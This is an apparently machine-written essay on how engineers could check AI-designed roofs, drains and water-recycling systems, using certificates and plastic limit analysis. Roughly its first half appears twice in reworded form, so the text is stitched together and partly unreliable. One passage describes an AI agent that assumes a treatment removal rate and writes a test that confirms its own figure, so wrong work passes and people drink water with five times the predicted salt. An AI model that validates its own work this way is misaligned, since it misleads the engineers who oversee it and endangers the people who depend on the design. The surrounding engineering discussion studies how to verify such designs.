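# AI-Designed Life-Support Infrastructure When No Human Can Check the Calculations

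## What it means that no human can verify a design

Life-support infrastructure consists of built systems whose failure can kill the people who depend on them. It includes structures, drains, and the equipment that recycles water, air and waste. Engineers have long used computers to design these systems, and AI systems now draft parts of the designs. AI could therefore produce a design that no engineer can check, which raises the question of what grounds, if any, people would have for relying on it.

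This section uses the example of an invented settlement, where four thousand people live in a cold, dry basin far from any river. A single roof, 200 metres across, covers their homes and keeps off the snow. Storms are rare but violent, and a network of drains carries the water away from the houses. A recycling loop supplies nearly all the drinking water by treating used water and returning it to the taps. If the roof falls, people die within seconds. If the drains are too small, a basement can flood within the hour. The recycling loop can fail so slowly that nobody notices for months, because a contaminant that the treatment barely removes builds up a little with every pass.

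### From brief to construction

The design starts with a brief, in which the client and engineers set down what the systems must do. The brief needs checking too, and the Institution of Engineers in Scotland, in *Control strategies for structural design*, advises engineers to make sure it identifies all the requirements and states them adequately.

A load is whatever a system has to bear: snow, wind and its own weight for the roof, a storm's runoff for the drains, a day's dirty water for the loop. Suppose 20 hectares of roof and slope drain to one main pipe, rain falls at 50 millimetres an hour, and 70% of it runs off. The pipe must then carry 7,000 cubic metres an hour, or about 1.9 cubic metres a second. Capacity is the most a system can bear before it fails or stops doing its job, and the safety factor is capacity divided by load. A pipe that can carry 2.9 cubic metres a second has a safety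 factor of about 1.5. The margin covers what nobody knows exactly, such as how bad the worst storm will be.

To find out whether capacity exceeds load, engineers need a model, a simplified description of the system that they can calculate with. For a plain beam with an even load, they need only one formula. The greatest bending moment (the turning effect that the beam must resist) equals the load per metre times the span squared, divided by eight. A 10-metre beam under 20 kilonewtons per metre has to resist 250 kilonewton-metres. No such formula exists for a large curved roof, so engineers use finite element analysis. They divide the structure into many small pieces that meet at points called nodes, write equations for how each piece resists movement, and require the forces at every node to balance. A solver, a program that computes physical behaviour from fixed equations, then solves all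 the equations together.

The recycling loop needs a mass balance, a calculation showing that what enters a system equals what leaves it plus what accumulates. Suppose each use adds 10 milligrams of a salt to a litre of water. If treatment removes half the salt on every pass, the level in the used water settles at 20 milligrams, because half of 20 plus another 10 is 20. If treatment removes only a tenth, the level climbs to 100. The arithmetic is simple in both cases, but the answer depends on the removal rate that someone entered.

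Engineers then turn the results into drawings, and someone else checks the work before a contractor builds from it. The Institution of Structural Engineers (IStructE), a British professional body, publishes a form for this check, the *Calculation model design and check certificate*. The checker who signs it confirms that the data are accurate, complete and appropriate, that the methods suit the problem, and that the results agree with the inputs and with expectations, but does not have to confirm repeating the arithmetic.

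Real design projects are messy, and mistakes can easily enter between the steps. In *Could AI design a bridge?*, Rustell (2025) puts analysis and calculation at only about 15% of design work, compared with 20% for finding information and 25% for writing reports. In his example of a bridge foundation, an engineer searches old emails for soil data, wonders which of two "final" spreadsheets is right, reruns the model, sends the report, and then finds a factor in another email thread that means redoing the work.

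### Where AI can enter

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write text or computer code on request. An agent is a language model that can use tools and works through a task in several steps, using the result of each step to choose the next. Engineers can use both at almost any stage of design. IStructE's *Implementing AI in structural engineering* lists finding design codes, helping to create finite element models, designing structural elements, writing reports and assessing existing structures. Some of this is already routine. Heyne Tillett Steel, a British engineering practice, uses AI-generated code to pass data between its structural and geotechnical models when it designs piled foundations.

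*Agentic Large Language Models for Automated Structural Analysis of 3D Frame Systems* (Geng, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) shows how such a system divides the work among agents. One agent converts a written description of a building frame into a structured file. Others work out the plan of each floor, place the nodes, beams and slabs, and connect the storeys with columns. Two more assign supports and loads. The last ones write a script for SAP2000, a commercial analysis program that does the calculation. On ten test frames, the scripts gave correct results in 90% of runs on average. The language models had few engineering decisions to make because the written description already specified the grid, loads, supports and materials.

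In *Can AI Co-Design Structures?* (Block, 2026), an agent builds and edits an early-stage structural model piece by piece from a loose prompt, so that an engineer can inspect and change it. Block calls the results preliminary.

The general-purpose models available in late 2026 can do more than either experiment showed. Franzen (2026) reports in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, can work across browsers, spreadsheets and desktop applications much as a person does. In principle, such an agent could operate the same analysis package that an engineer uses. OpenAI's *Accelerating engineering for the physical world*, published in early November, describes how the company's models help its staff design, simulate and build mechanical and electrical products. OpenAI released its newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. IBTimes UK reported in *OpenAI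 Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) that, on a benchmark about real spreadsheets and reports, the model answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. These are a vendor's claims about its own products, and designing a circuit board is very different from designing a 200-metre roof. Still, they make it reasonable to plan for agents that carry a design through several steps unaided.

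### Too large, too fast, too unfamiliar

Engineers use "verify" more narrowly than people do in everyday speech. *Avoiding modelling errors* (2024), an article in IStructE's journal, distinguishes validation, which checks whether the engineer put the right question to the software, from verification, which checks whether the answer is right. More fully, verification shows that the calculations correctly solve the stated problem and meet the stated requirements, while validation shows that the stated problem and its model match the real world. The definitions vary slightly between documents. Infosteel's *Steel Buildings in Europe*, for instance, counts a careful check of the input data as part of verification. In the settlement, verification would confirm that the salt level follows from the assumed removal rate, and validation would establish whether the treatment actually achieves that rate,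 probably by running dirty water through a test rig.

People who say that no human can verify a design may have any of three obstacles in mind.

The design may be too large for anyone to repeat its calculations by hand. *Sydney Opera House* (Debney, 2024) mentions a present-day computer model of one of that building's roofs. The model has 1,304 nodes, and Debney's computer solves it in less than two seconds. If each node can move in three directions and turn about three axes, the model has 7,824 unknowns, and the textbook method of solving that many equations takes roughly 160 billion multiplications. A person doing one every ten seconds, without sleep, would need about 50,000 years. Solvers save a great deal of work by skipping the zeros, but even a hundredth of the work would take a person 500 years.

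A design may also arrive too fast for the available engineers to check. Robert Otani of the engineering firm Thornton Tomasetti told the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) that his firm has an AI application that takes seconds to produce building designs that would take a team weeks. The settlement needs to check only the roof it will build, even if its agent produces 200 versions overnight and properly checking them all, at two weeks each, would take one engineer nearly eight years. Speed becomes a real obstacle when the design keeps changing after the check, or when there are too few engineers to check even one version. Clough (1958) gave staff shortages as one reason engineering firms were looking at computers.

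The third obstacle is that a design may be too unfamiliar for any engineer to understand. With an ordinary roof, an engineer can follow the snow load from the covering to the beams, down the columns and into the ground, and can predict what happens if one column fails. An AI might instead design a roof in which thousands of irregular members share the load in a pattern nobody can describe, or a recycling loop that stays clean only under a dosing schedule no chemist can explain. More time and staff might not help people understand such designs.

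Nobody can trace in detail how a language model arrives at its output, but that output may be an ordinary steel frame that any competent engineer can analyse. The frames that Geng and colleagues tested stand on rectangular grids and rise at most seven storeys. For such buildings, unfamiliar designs are still hypothetical, whereas designs too large for a person to recalculate have been normal for about sixty years.

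### What engineers stopped checking

The design of the Sydney Opera House shows engineers moving from hand calculation to computers. Its roof went through as many as 12 versions between 1957 and 1963, and each revision made large amounts of earlier analysis useless. The engineering firm Arup rented a Ferranti Pegasus computer by the hour. Trafas White's *Computers and the Sydney Opera House* cites an estimate that the computer work up to 1962 would have taken the engineers another ten years by hand. Debney notes that Arup had already used computers to some extent in the late 1950s for large sets of equations, so Trafas White slightly overstates the change when she writes that engineers in the building industry did not use them before this project. Debney reports that the largest model of the roof had 136 joints, took three weeks to prepare and ran for four hours.

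In 1956, an engineer could still conceivably have repeated a computer's calculation by hand. Clough and Wilson (1999) recall in *Early Finite Element Research at Berkeley* that the IBM 701 that arrived at the University of California, Berkeley, that year could solve about 40 equations at a time. Solving that many by hand would take about 21,000 multiplications, or about 60 hours at ten seconds each. By 1960 the two men had a fully automated finite element program. The user supplied little more than the positions of the nodes and a list of which pieces joined them, and engineers without a strong background in the underlying mathematics could now solve practical problems even if they couldn't derive the answers themselves.

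A sceptical colleague, Karl Pister, challenged Clough to try the method on problems with known solutions. One was a plate with an elliptical hole, which an inexperienced student divided into elements. At the edge of the hole, where stress is highest, the program gave 564 against a theoretical value of 700, almost a fifth too low. The error came from the approximation, so repeating the computer's arithmetic would have given 564 again. It was found because somebody compared the result with an answer obtained in another way.

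Checking practice moved in the same direction. In 1970 the New York firm Silman asked the city's Department of Buildings how to file calculations done by its beam-design program. The department suggested that the firm work some prototype cases by hand and submit the computer's results beside them, which became the firm's standard protocol, according to Architectural Record's *Structural Design and Thinking in Approximations*. Officials could then accept the program's later results without anyone working each one by hand. Arup told engineers not to use the computer unless they already knew the order of magnitude of the answer, and made them show enough preliminary analysis before it gave them computer time.

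When IStructE published guidelines on computer calculation in 2002, it rightly reasoned that slow manual methods had given designers time to reconsider their models, and that fast software took this time away unless they made a deliberate effort, as ENR reported in *Book Stresses Stopping to Think* (2002). IStructE promises that its new guide, *Calculation models* (2026), will likewise teach readers to form a clear conceptual model before they open any software, and to avoid the dangers hidden in automated workflows and default settings.

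### Does AI change anything?

One can conclude from this history that AI changes nothing, because engineers stopped repeating the arithmetic two generations ago. They check the inputs, the model and the plausibility of the results, and they can do that whoever or whatever produced the design. The language-model companion to IStructE's *Calculation models* gives this view some support. It describes a language model as "just a piece of software", holds the user responsible for the output, and advises checkers to treat the work as they would a graduate engineer's. Graduates also choose wrong assumptions, and the profession has always been able to manage their mistakes.

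I think this is right about arithmetic. The same document, parts of which date from June 2025, warns that language models make arithmetic mistakes and invent formulae, but an agent that uses SAP2000 for its calculations avoids the arithmetic mistakes. The agent's script is also plain text, so an engineer can read it, and it doesn't change once written.

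## What it means that no human can verify a design

Life-support infrastructure means built systems whose failure can kill the people who depend on them, including structures, drains, and the plant that recycles water, air and waste. Engineers have long used computers to design these systems, and AI systems now draft parts of the designs. An AI system could produce a design that no engineer is able to check, and people would then have to decide what grounds, if any, they have for relying on it.

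In an invented settlement, four thousand people live in a cold, dry basin far from any river. A single roof, 200 metres across, covers their homes and keeps off the snow. Storms are rare but violent, and drains carry the water away from the houses. Nearly all the drinking water comes from a recycling loop, which treats used water and returns it to the taps. If the roof falls, people die within seconds. If the drains are too small, a basement can flood within the hour. The loop can fail so slowly that nobody notices for months, because a contaminant that the treatment barely removes builds up with every pass.

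### From brief to construction

The design starts with a brief, in which the client and engineers set down what the systems must do. Even the brief needs checking, and *Control strategies for structural design*, from the Institution of Engineers in Scotland, advises engineers to make sure that it identifies all the requirements and states them adequately.

A load is whatever a system has to bear: snow, wind and its own weight for the roof, a storm's runoff for the drains, a day's dirty water for the loop. Suppose 20 hectares of roof and slope drain to one main pipe, rain falls at 50 millimetres an hour, and 70% of it runs off. The pipe must then carry 7,000 cubic metres an hour, or about 1.9 cubic metres a second. Capacity is the most a system can bear before it fails or stops doing its job, and the safety factor is the ratio of capacity to load. A pipe that can carry 2.9 cubic metres a second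 has a safety factor of about 1.5. The margin allows for uncertainties, such as how bad the worst storm will be.

To find out whether capacity exceeds load, engineers need a model, a simplified description of the system that they can calculate with. For a plain beam with an even load, the greatest bending moment (the turning effect that the beam must resist) equals the load per metre times the span squared, divided by eight. A 10-metre beam under 20 kilonewtons per metre has to resist 250 kilonewton-metres. No such formula exists for a large irregular roof, so engineers use finite element analysis. They divide the structure into many small pieces that meet at points called nodes, write equations for how each piece resists movement, and require the forces at every node to balance. A solver, a program that computes physical behaviour from fixed equations, then solves all the equations together.

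The recycling loop needs a mass balance, which shows that what enters a system equals what leaves it plus what accumulates. Suppose each use adds 10 milligrams of salt to a litre of water. If treatment removes half the salt on every pass, the level in the used water settles at 20 milligrams per litre, since half of 20 plus another 10 is 20. If treatment removes only a tenth, the level climbs to 100. The arithmetic is easy in both cases, but the answer depends on the removal rate someone entered.

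Engineers then turn the results into drawings, and someone else checks the work before a contractor builds from it. The Institution of Structural Engineers (IStructE), a professional body based in Britain, publishes a form for this check, the *Calculation model design and check certificate*. The checker who signs it confirms that the data are accurate, complete and appropriate, that the methods suit the problem, and that the results agree with the inputs and with expectations, but not that they have repeated the arithmetic.

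In real projects, mistakes can easily get in between the steps of design work. Rustell (2025), in *Could AI design a bridge?*, estimates that analysis and calculation make up only about 15% of that work, compared with 20% for finding information and 25% for writing reports. In his bridge example, an engineer searches old emails for soil data, wonders which of two "final" spreadsheets is right, reruns the model, sends off the report, and then finds a factor in another email thread that means doing it again.

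### Where AI can enter

A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, so it can write text or computer code on request. An agent is a language model that uses tools to work through a task in several steps, choosing each step based on the result of the last. Engineers can use either at almost any stage of their work. IStructE's *Implementing AI in structural engineering* lists finding design codes, helping to create finite element models, designing structural elements, writing reports and assessing existing structures. Some of these uses are already routine. Heyne Tillett Steel, an engineering practice, uses AI-generated code to analyse models across different software packages, and its structural and geotechnical teams work this way on piled foundations.

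*Agentic Large Language Models for Automated Structural Analysis of 3D Frame Systems* (Geng, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a system divides the work among agents. One agent reads a written description of a building frame and organises it into a structured file. Others work out the plan of each floor, place the nodes, beams and slabs, and connect the storeys with columns. Two more assign supports and loads. The last ones write a script for SAP2000, a commercial analysis program, which does the calculation. On ten test frames, the scripts gave correct results in 90% of runs on average. But the language models had few engineering decisions to make, because the written description already fixed the grid, loads, supports and materials.

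*Can AI Co-Design Structures?* (Block, 2026) addresses an earlier stage of design. Given a prompt, an agent builds and edits a structural model through a series of controlled operations, so that an engineer can inspect and change it. Block calls the results preliminary.

The general-purpose models of late 2026 can do a wider range of tasks than the systems in either experiment. OpenAI designed GPT-6 Astra, released in September, to work across browsers, spreadsheets and desktop applications much as a person does (Franzen, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, 2026). In principle, such an agent could operate the same analysis package that an engineer uses. *Accelerating engineering for the physical world*, which OpenAI published in early November, describes how its models help engineers design, simulate and build mechanical and electrical products. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November and says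 the model answered 62.5% of the questions in a benchmark on real spreadsheets and reports correctly on all five attempts (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026). These are a vendor's claims about its own products, and designing a circuit board is very different from designing a 200-metre roof, but the claims make it reasonable to plan for agents that carry a design through several steps unaided.

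### Too large, too fast, too unfamiliar

Engineers use "verify" more narrowly than people do in everyday speech. Verification means showing that the calculations correctly solve the stated problem and meet the stated requirements, while validation means showing that the stated problem and its model match the real world. *Avoiding modelling errors* (2024), an article in the journal *The Structural Engineer*, describes validation as asking whether engineers gave the software the right question, and verification as asking whether they got the right answer. The boundary varies slightly between documents. Infosteel's *Steel Buildings in Europe*, for instance, counts a careful check of the input data as part of verification. In the settlement, verification would confirm that the salt level follows from the assumed removal rate. Validation would mean finding out, probably by running dirty water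 through a test rig, whether the treatment achieves that rate.

People who say that no human can verify a design may have any of three obstacles in mind.

The design may be too large for anyone to repeat its calculations by hand. Debney (2024), in *Sydney Opera House*, mentions a present-day computer model of one of the building's roofs that has 1,304 nodes and runs in less than two seconds. If each node can move in three directions and turn about three axes, the model has 7,824 unknowns, and the textbook method of solving that many equations takes roughly 160 billion multiplications. A person doing one every ten seconds, without sleep, would need some 50,000 years. Solvers save a great deal of work by skipping the zeros in the equations, but even a hundredth of the work would take that person five centuries.

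A design may also arrive faster than the available people can check it. Robert Otani of the engineering firm Thornton Tomasetti told the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) that his firm has an AI application that takes seconds to produce building designs that would take a team weeks. If the settlement's agent produced 200 versions of the roof overnight and an engineer needed two weeks to check each one properly, checking them all would take that engineer nearly eight years. But the settlement will build only one roof, so only that version needs a check. Checking is still an obstacle when the design keeps changing afterwards, or when there are too few engineers to check even one version. Clough (1958) gave staff shortages as one reason engineering organisations were looking at computers.

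A design may also be too unfamiliar for any engineer to understand, and more time and staff might not help. An engineer who looks at an ordinary roof can follow the snow load from the covering to the beams, down the columns and into the ground, and can predict what happens if one column fails. Nobody could do this for a roof in which thousands of irregular members shared the load in a pattern that nobody could describe. Similarly, a recycling loop might stay clean only under a dosing schedule that no chemist can explain.

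Nobody can trace in detail how a language model arrives at its output, but the output may be an ordinary steel frame that any competent engineer can analyse. The frames that Geng and colleagues tested have rectangular grids and at most seven storeys. Work of this kind has not yet produced designs that are unfamiliar to engineers, though engineers have worked with designs too large to recalculate for about sixty years.

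### What engineers stopped checking

The design of the Sydney Opera House shows engineers beginning to rely on computer calculations. Its roof went through as many as 12 versions between 1957 and 1963, and the revisions made large amounts of earlier analysis useless. The engineering firm Arup rented time on a Ferranti Pegasus computer by the hour. Trafas White, in *Computers and the Sydney Opera House*, cites an estimate that the computer work up to 1962 would have taken the engineers another ten years by hand. She also writes that engineers in the building industry did not use computers before this project. This may be slightly overstated, since Debney notes that Arup had already used them to some extent in the late 1950s for large sets of equations. Debney also reports that the largest model of the roof had 136 joints, took three weeks to prepare and ran for four hours.

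In 1956 an engineer could still conceivably have repeated a computer's calculation by hand. The IBM 701 that arrived at the University of California, Berkeley, that year could solve about 40 equations at a time, as Clough and Wilson (1999) recall in *Early Finite Element Research at Berkeley*. Solving that many by hand takes some 21,000 multiplications, or about 60 hours at ten seconds each. By 1960 the two men had a fully automated finite element program. The user supplied little more than the positions of the nodes and a list of which pieces joined them, and engineers without a strong background in the underlying mathematics could now solve practical problems, even if they could not derive the answers themselves.

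A sceptical colleague, Karl Pister, challenged Clough to try the method on classical problems. They chose a plate with an elliptical hole, and an inexperienced student divided it into elements. At the point of highest stress, the program gave 564 against a theoretical value of 700, almost a fifth too low. Rechecking the computer's arithmetic would have produced 564 again. The error came from the approximation, and somebody found it by comparing the result with an answer from another source.

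In 1970 the engineering firm Silman asked New York City's Department of Buildings how to file the calculations from its beam-design program. The department suggested that the firm work some prototype cases by hand and submit them with the computer's results, and this became its standard protocol, according to Architectural Record's *Structural Design and Thinking in Approximations*. Officials therefore judged the program on sample cases. Trafas White quotes Arup's maxim that engineers should not use the computer unless they knew the order of magnitude of the answer. Arup also made engineers show enough preliminary analysis before it gave them computer time.

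IStructE published guidelines on computer calculation in 2002 because, as ENR reported in *Book Stresses Stopping to Think* (2002), slow manual methods had given designers time to reconsider their models, and fast software took this time away unless they made a deliberate effort to keep it. Similarly, IStructE promises that its new guide, *Calculation models* (2026), will teach readers to form a clear conceptual model before they open any software, and to avoid the dangers hidden in automated workflows and default settings.

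### Does AI change anything?

One can conclude from this history that AI changes nothing, because engineers stopped repeating the arithmetic two generations ago. They check the inputs, the model and the plausibility of the results, and they can do the same whoever or whatever produced the design. IStructE gives this view some support in the language-model companion to *Calculation models*. It calls language models "just a piece of software", holds the person who used one responsible for the output, and advises checkers to treat the work as though a graduate engineer had produced it. On this view, the profession can handle a language model's wrong assumptions as it has always handled those of graduates.

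The argument is right about arithmetic. IStructE warns, with examples from June 2025, that language models make mistakes in long calculations and invent formulae, but an agent that uses SAP2000 for its calculations avoids the first problem. An engineer can also read the agent's script, which is plain text.

The problem is in the steps before the arithmetic. New York's protocol made sense because Silman's program was fixed. Once it had matched the hand calculations on the prototypes, it would apply the same rules to the next beam. A language model can't be relied on to do the same. Geng and colleagues ran every description ten times and measured the share of runs that were correct, which would be unnecessary for a program that returns the same answer each time.

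An agent may also choose the model and the assumptions, choices that engineers kept for themselves when they handed over the calculations. Rustell imagines an assistant that collects the latest soil data, updates the model and optimises three options. Although he runs an AI company, he warns that a chain of difficult automated steps makes "a fragile and opaque system", and that its users may lack the skills to validate it. In *The hidden friction in AI-assisted Engineering*, Rouleau and Ghidella, who work for the modelling-software company MathWorks, write that an agent can produce models, scripts and tests that all run successfully and still miss the constraints of the real system. In the settlement, an agent might assume that treatment removes half the salt, compute a level of 20 milligrams, and write a test that confirms 20 milligrams. If the true removal rate is a tenth, the test still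 passes, but people drink from a loop with five times as much salt as the design predicts.

A graduate could make that mistake too, but a graduate who is unsure of the removal rate will often ask, whereas IStructE describes language models as overconfident and unlikely to ask for help. Stephanie Slocum, an engineer whom ASCE interviewed, concludes that she should not give an AI system any task whose result she cannot personally vet, a rule that would exclude the unfamiliar design.

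The extent of the change therefore depends on who wrote down the assumptions. If an engineer wrote them and the agent only turned them into a script, a checker can compare the script with the engineer's text line by line, and the old practice stays almost the same. If the agent picked the storm, the supports and the removal rate, the checker has no engineer's intention to compare them with and must work out independently what they should be, which is a large part of redoing the design.

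## Checking a design without repeating its calculation

Even when a checker has to work out an agent's assumptions from scratch, the calculation that follows from them can be much easier to check, because confirming an answer sometimes takes far less work than finding it.

Suppose a program reports that 18 is the largest whole number that divides both 252 and 198. A doubtful user could test every larger number. But if the program also supplies 4 and −5, the user can check the answer in a minute by confirming that 18 divides both numbers and that 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18. Any number that divides both 252 and 198 also divides the left side of that equation, so it must divide 18 and cannot be larger than 18.

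The 4 and the −5 are a certificate. A certificate for a design is data delivered with it that lets a simple procedure confirm some property of the design without repeating the search for it. Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues (2013), in *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations*, use greatest common divisors to introduce programs that produce a certificate with every answer. A separate program, the checker, takes the question, the answer and the certificate, and accepts or rejects them. The check is just as good whether the 18 came from a slow search, a lucky guess or a language model, which makes certificates attractive for designs whose origin nobody can inspect.

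The user learns less from a rejection. Either the answer is wrong, or it is right and the certificate fails to prove it.

### How simple the check has to be

*GraphTrials* (2024), a paper on visual proofs, lists three properties that computer scientists expect of a certificate. It should be valid only if the answer is right, checking it should be trivial, and there should be a simple proof that a valid certificate guarantees a right answer. The paper notes that "trivial" and "simple" are vague, which matters in practice because work can move from the designer to the checker. *A proof system for graph (non)-isomorphism verification* (2021) describes such a shift in programs that decide whether a long list of logical conditions can all hold at once. Early programs produced proofs that were very easy to check but much harder to generate, while modern programs mostly produce proofs that are easier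 to generate but harder to check. The settlement would want its designer to do the extra work needed to make its proofs easy to check.

Even a simple checker can be wrong. The developers of LEDA, a software library for problems about networks, adopted certificates around 1995. According to *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (2019), they argued that their checkers were so simple that anyone could see they were correct. Alkassar and colleagues then set out to prove by machine that the checkers were correct. One of LEDA's programs pairs up as many points of a network as it can, using only the network's own links. The program and its description fill 15 pages, and the checker fits on one. The checker turned out to be wrong because it never confirmed that the links in the answer belonged to the network.

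A drainage system is also a network, with manholes as its points and pipes as its links. A designer can prove that every inlet connects to the outfall by listing pipes that form a branching tree and reach every manhole. If some inlets are cut off, the designer can prove it by listing a group of manholes that no pipe joins to the rest. Anyone with the drawings can check either list, although neither shows that the pipes run downhill. A checker with LEDA's fault would accept a tree of pipes that are not in the drawings.

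A fault in the checker does harm only when the designer also makes a mistake that the checker misses. *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* reports that several years of intensive use revealed no error in the LEDA library's network programs.

### A certificate for a beam

Structural engineers had certificates long before LEDA did. Their certificates rely on how steel beams collapse. When a beam bends too far, the steel yields at the top and bottom faces first and then through the whole depth. The beam then keeps turning at the yielded point, called a plastic hinge, without resisting any more strongly. Engineers call the greatest moment that the cross-section can resist its plastic moment. One hinge does not necessarily make the beam collapse, because further load can pass to parts with spare strength. The beam collapses when it has enough hinges to move freely, an arrangement called a mechanism.

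Limit analysis finds the collapse load with two theorems. The lower-bound theorem holds that a structure can carry a load if some distribution of internal forces balances that load and nowhere exceeds the strength of the material. The upper-bound theorem holds that, for any possible collapse mechanism, the structure cannot carry more than the load whose work equals the energy the hinges absorb as the mechanism moves. *Extended limit design theorems for continuous media* (Drucker, Prager and Greenberg, 1952) extended earlier results on safe loads to any perfectly plastic material (one that goes on yielding at constant stress) and to any history of loading, so an engineer doesn't need to know the order in which loads such as snow and wind were applied.

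The certificate can use any set of forces that balances the load and stays within the structure's strength, even if the real forces are different. A checker can therefore accept a set that meets these conditions from a solver, a textbook or an AI system.

Take a beam with a span of 8 metres and a plastic moment of 400 kilonewton-metres, whose supports hold both ends rigid. It carries w kilonewtons on every metre. On plain supports, the moment in the middle would be w × 8² / 8, or 8w. Rigid ends take some of this. If each end takes the same moment, the rule for balance is

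end moment + middle moment = 8w.

A cautious designer might ignore the ends' resistance and set the moment there to zero. The moment in the middle is then the full 8w, which reaches 400 when w is 50. This moment diagram proves that the beam can safely carry 50 kilonewtons per metre.

An ordinary structural analysis, which assumes that the steel springs back, puts two-thirds of the total at the ends. The ends reach 400 when w is 75, while the middle is still at 200. The best diagram puts 400 at the ends and 400 in the middle, for a total of 800, so the beam can carry 100 kilonewtons per metre, twice the load established from the cautious diagram. These results agree with the general formulas in *Limit Analysis*, lecture notes by Welleman (2021) from Delft University of Technology. For a plastic moment M and span l, hinges first form at 12M/l² and the beam collapses at 16M/l².

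No diagram can prove the beam safe for a load above 100. Suppose hinges form at both ends and in the middle, and each half of the beam tilts by a small angle θ. The end hinges turn by θ each and the middle hinge by 2θ, so together they absorb 400 × 4θ, or 1,600θ. The middle drops by 4θ metres and the load drops by half as much on average, so over 8 metres the load does 16wθ of work. This equals the work absorbed by the hinges when w is 100. If w is any higher, the load does more work than the hinges can absorb, and the beam collapses.

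The designer can also pick the wrong mechanism. With the inner hinge 3 metres from one end instead of 4, the same calculation gives almost 107. This is more dangerous than a poor moment diagram, which wastes steel, because it overstates the strength of the beam and may get somebody killed. It is also hard to be sure that a mechanism is the right one. Welleman's notes include a frame with nine possible hinge positions that needs up to five hinges to collapse, and five positions out of nine can be chosen in 126 ways. Anyone who wants evidence that the settlement's roof will stand should therefore ask for a set of balanced forces, and use mechanisms to look for weaknesses.

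### Why the two bounds meet

The hinge angles in the mechanism were in the proportions 1, 2 and 1. Multiply the three moments by those numbers, and every balanced diagram, including one with unequal ends, satisfies

left moment + 2 × middle moment + right moment = 16w.

No moment can exceed 400, so 16w cannot exceed 1,600. The mechanism shows how to combine the balance equations into a limit on the load. Mathematicians use the term duality for the link between finding the highest load that balanced forces can support and finding the lowest limit that a mechanism sets.

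*Automated formulation and resolution of limit analysis problems* (Bleyer and Hassen, 2020) sets out the general version for beams, plates, shells and solids. One problem is to find the largest load factor λ for which internal forces can balance λ times the load without exceeding what the material can resist at any point. The dual problem is to minimise the energy that a mechanism absorbs, with its movement scaled so that the load does one unit of work. Under mathematical assumptions that seldom matter in practice, both problems have the same answer. A designer can supply a feasible solution to each, and the checker then knows that the true collapse load lies between the two loads they give.

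Both problems are convex, which means any weighted average of two acceptable solutions is also acceptable. For example, if two sets of forces balance the same load within the material's strength, so does their average. A computer can therefore improve a solution step by step without getting stuck on one that is better than similar solutions but not the best overall.

Solving the computer model of a Sydney Opera House roof by hand would take centuries. The certificate saves most of that work, because confirming that a given set of forces balances takes only six sums for each node, or 7,824 in all. At five minutes a sum, a person would finish in about four months of ordinary working weeks, and would then have to compare the forces in each member with its strength. A short computer program could do both checks almost instantly, and an engineer could read the whole program.

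Continuous shells and slabs are harder because their forces must balance at every point, not just at the nodes. Bleyer and Hassen therefore use special elements to obtain true lower bounds. The stresses from an ordinary finite element analysis will not normally serve as a certificate for a concrete shell. Upper bounds are also difficult for slabs. One traditional method divides a slab into flat pieces that fold along straight lines. Bleyer, Carlier and colleagues (2014) point out in *A Γ-Convergence Result for the Upper Bound Limit Analysis of Plates* that this method generally misses the exact collapse load, however small the pieces are. The result depends heavily on how the lines are laid out.

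Engineers have long used the balanced-forces approach on domes. In 1748 Poleni treated a masonry dome as a set of separate slices, each standing as an arch. This leaves out the help that neighbouring slices give each other, so it errs on the side of caution. Nodargi and Bisegna (2021), in *Collapse capacity of masonry domes under horizontal loads*, compute the largest sideways push a dome can resist, as a share of its own weight. They assume that the masonry has no strength in tension, unlimited strength in compression, and only friction to stop it sliding. Their program searches for balanced forces, and duality gives them the collapse mechanism and the expected cracks without a separate calculation. They also compared its results with experiments in which other researchers had tilted small model domes until they fell, a good example of a certificate and a physical test supporting each other.

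### When the structural proof fails

The lower-bound theorem has conditions, and a checker who only adds up forces will not notice when a design breaks them.

The material must be ductile, able to stretch a long way before it breaks. To carry 100 kilonewtons per metre, the ends of the beam have to keep resisting 400 kilonewton-metres while they turn. Suppose the welds there crack at 400 kilonewton-metres instead, which happens when the load reaches 75 kilonewtons per metre. The ends then stop resisting, and the middle has to take 8 × 75, or 600 kilonewton-metres. The beam falls at three-quarters of its certified safe load, although every sum in the certificate is correct. This is a real worry in the settlement because some steels become brittle in the cold.

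When blocks or soil slide without spreading apart, the two theorems don't hold in their usual form, and the structure may have more than one possible collapse load.

The structure must not buckle. A slender member in compression can bow sideways at a load far below the one at which its material yields. For example, a steel tube 114 millimetres across and 6 metres long, with a 6-millimetre wall and a yield stress of 355 newtons per square millimetre, would yield at about 720 kilonewtons. If its ends are free to turn, the standard buckling formula gives a limit of only about 170 kilonewtons. The formula is π²EI/L², where E is the stiffness of the steel, I depends on the shape of the cross-section, and L is the length. A certificate based on strength alone would therefore overstate the tube's capacity more than fourfold. A wide, light roof may have thousands of members like this.

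Displacements must also stay small, because the balance equations describe the structure in its original shape. Limit analysis does not show how far the structure moves. *Plastic Capacity Analysis by Hand* (2024), teaching material from the University of British Columbia, warns that movements may become excessive before the structure reaches its ultimate capacity. When the load on the example beam rises by a third, from 75 to 100 kilonewtons per metre, the sag in the middle grows to 2.7 times what it was. On a flat roof, meltwater can collect in the sag, and its weight deepens the sag further.

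Engineers can address these problems by testing the steel and welds for ductility, analyzing stability to check for buckling, and calculating how far the roof moves. They need this evidence in addition to the certificate, which only removes the need to search for the forces.

### Uncertain loads and strengths

The certificate for the beam also assumed one exact strength and one pattern of load. If the plastic moment might be anywhere between 360 and 440, the checker can use 360, and the safe load falls from 100 to 90. *Robust limit analysis theory for computing worst-case limit loads under uncertainties* (Bleyer and Leclère, 2022) extends this idea to whole structures. Engineers specify a range for every uncertain quantity, without needing to know how probable each value is, and look for a load that is safe everywhere in that range.

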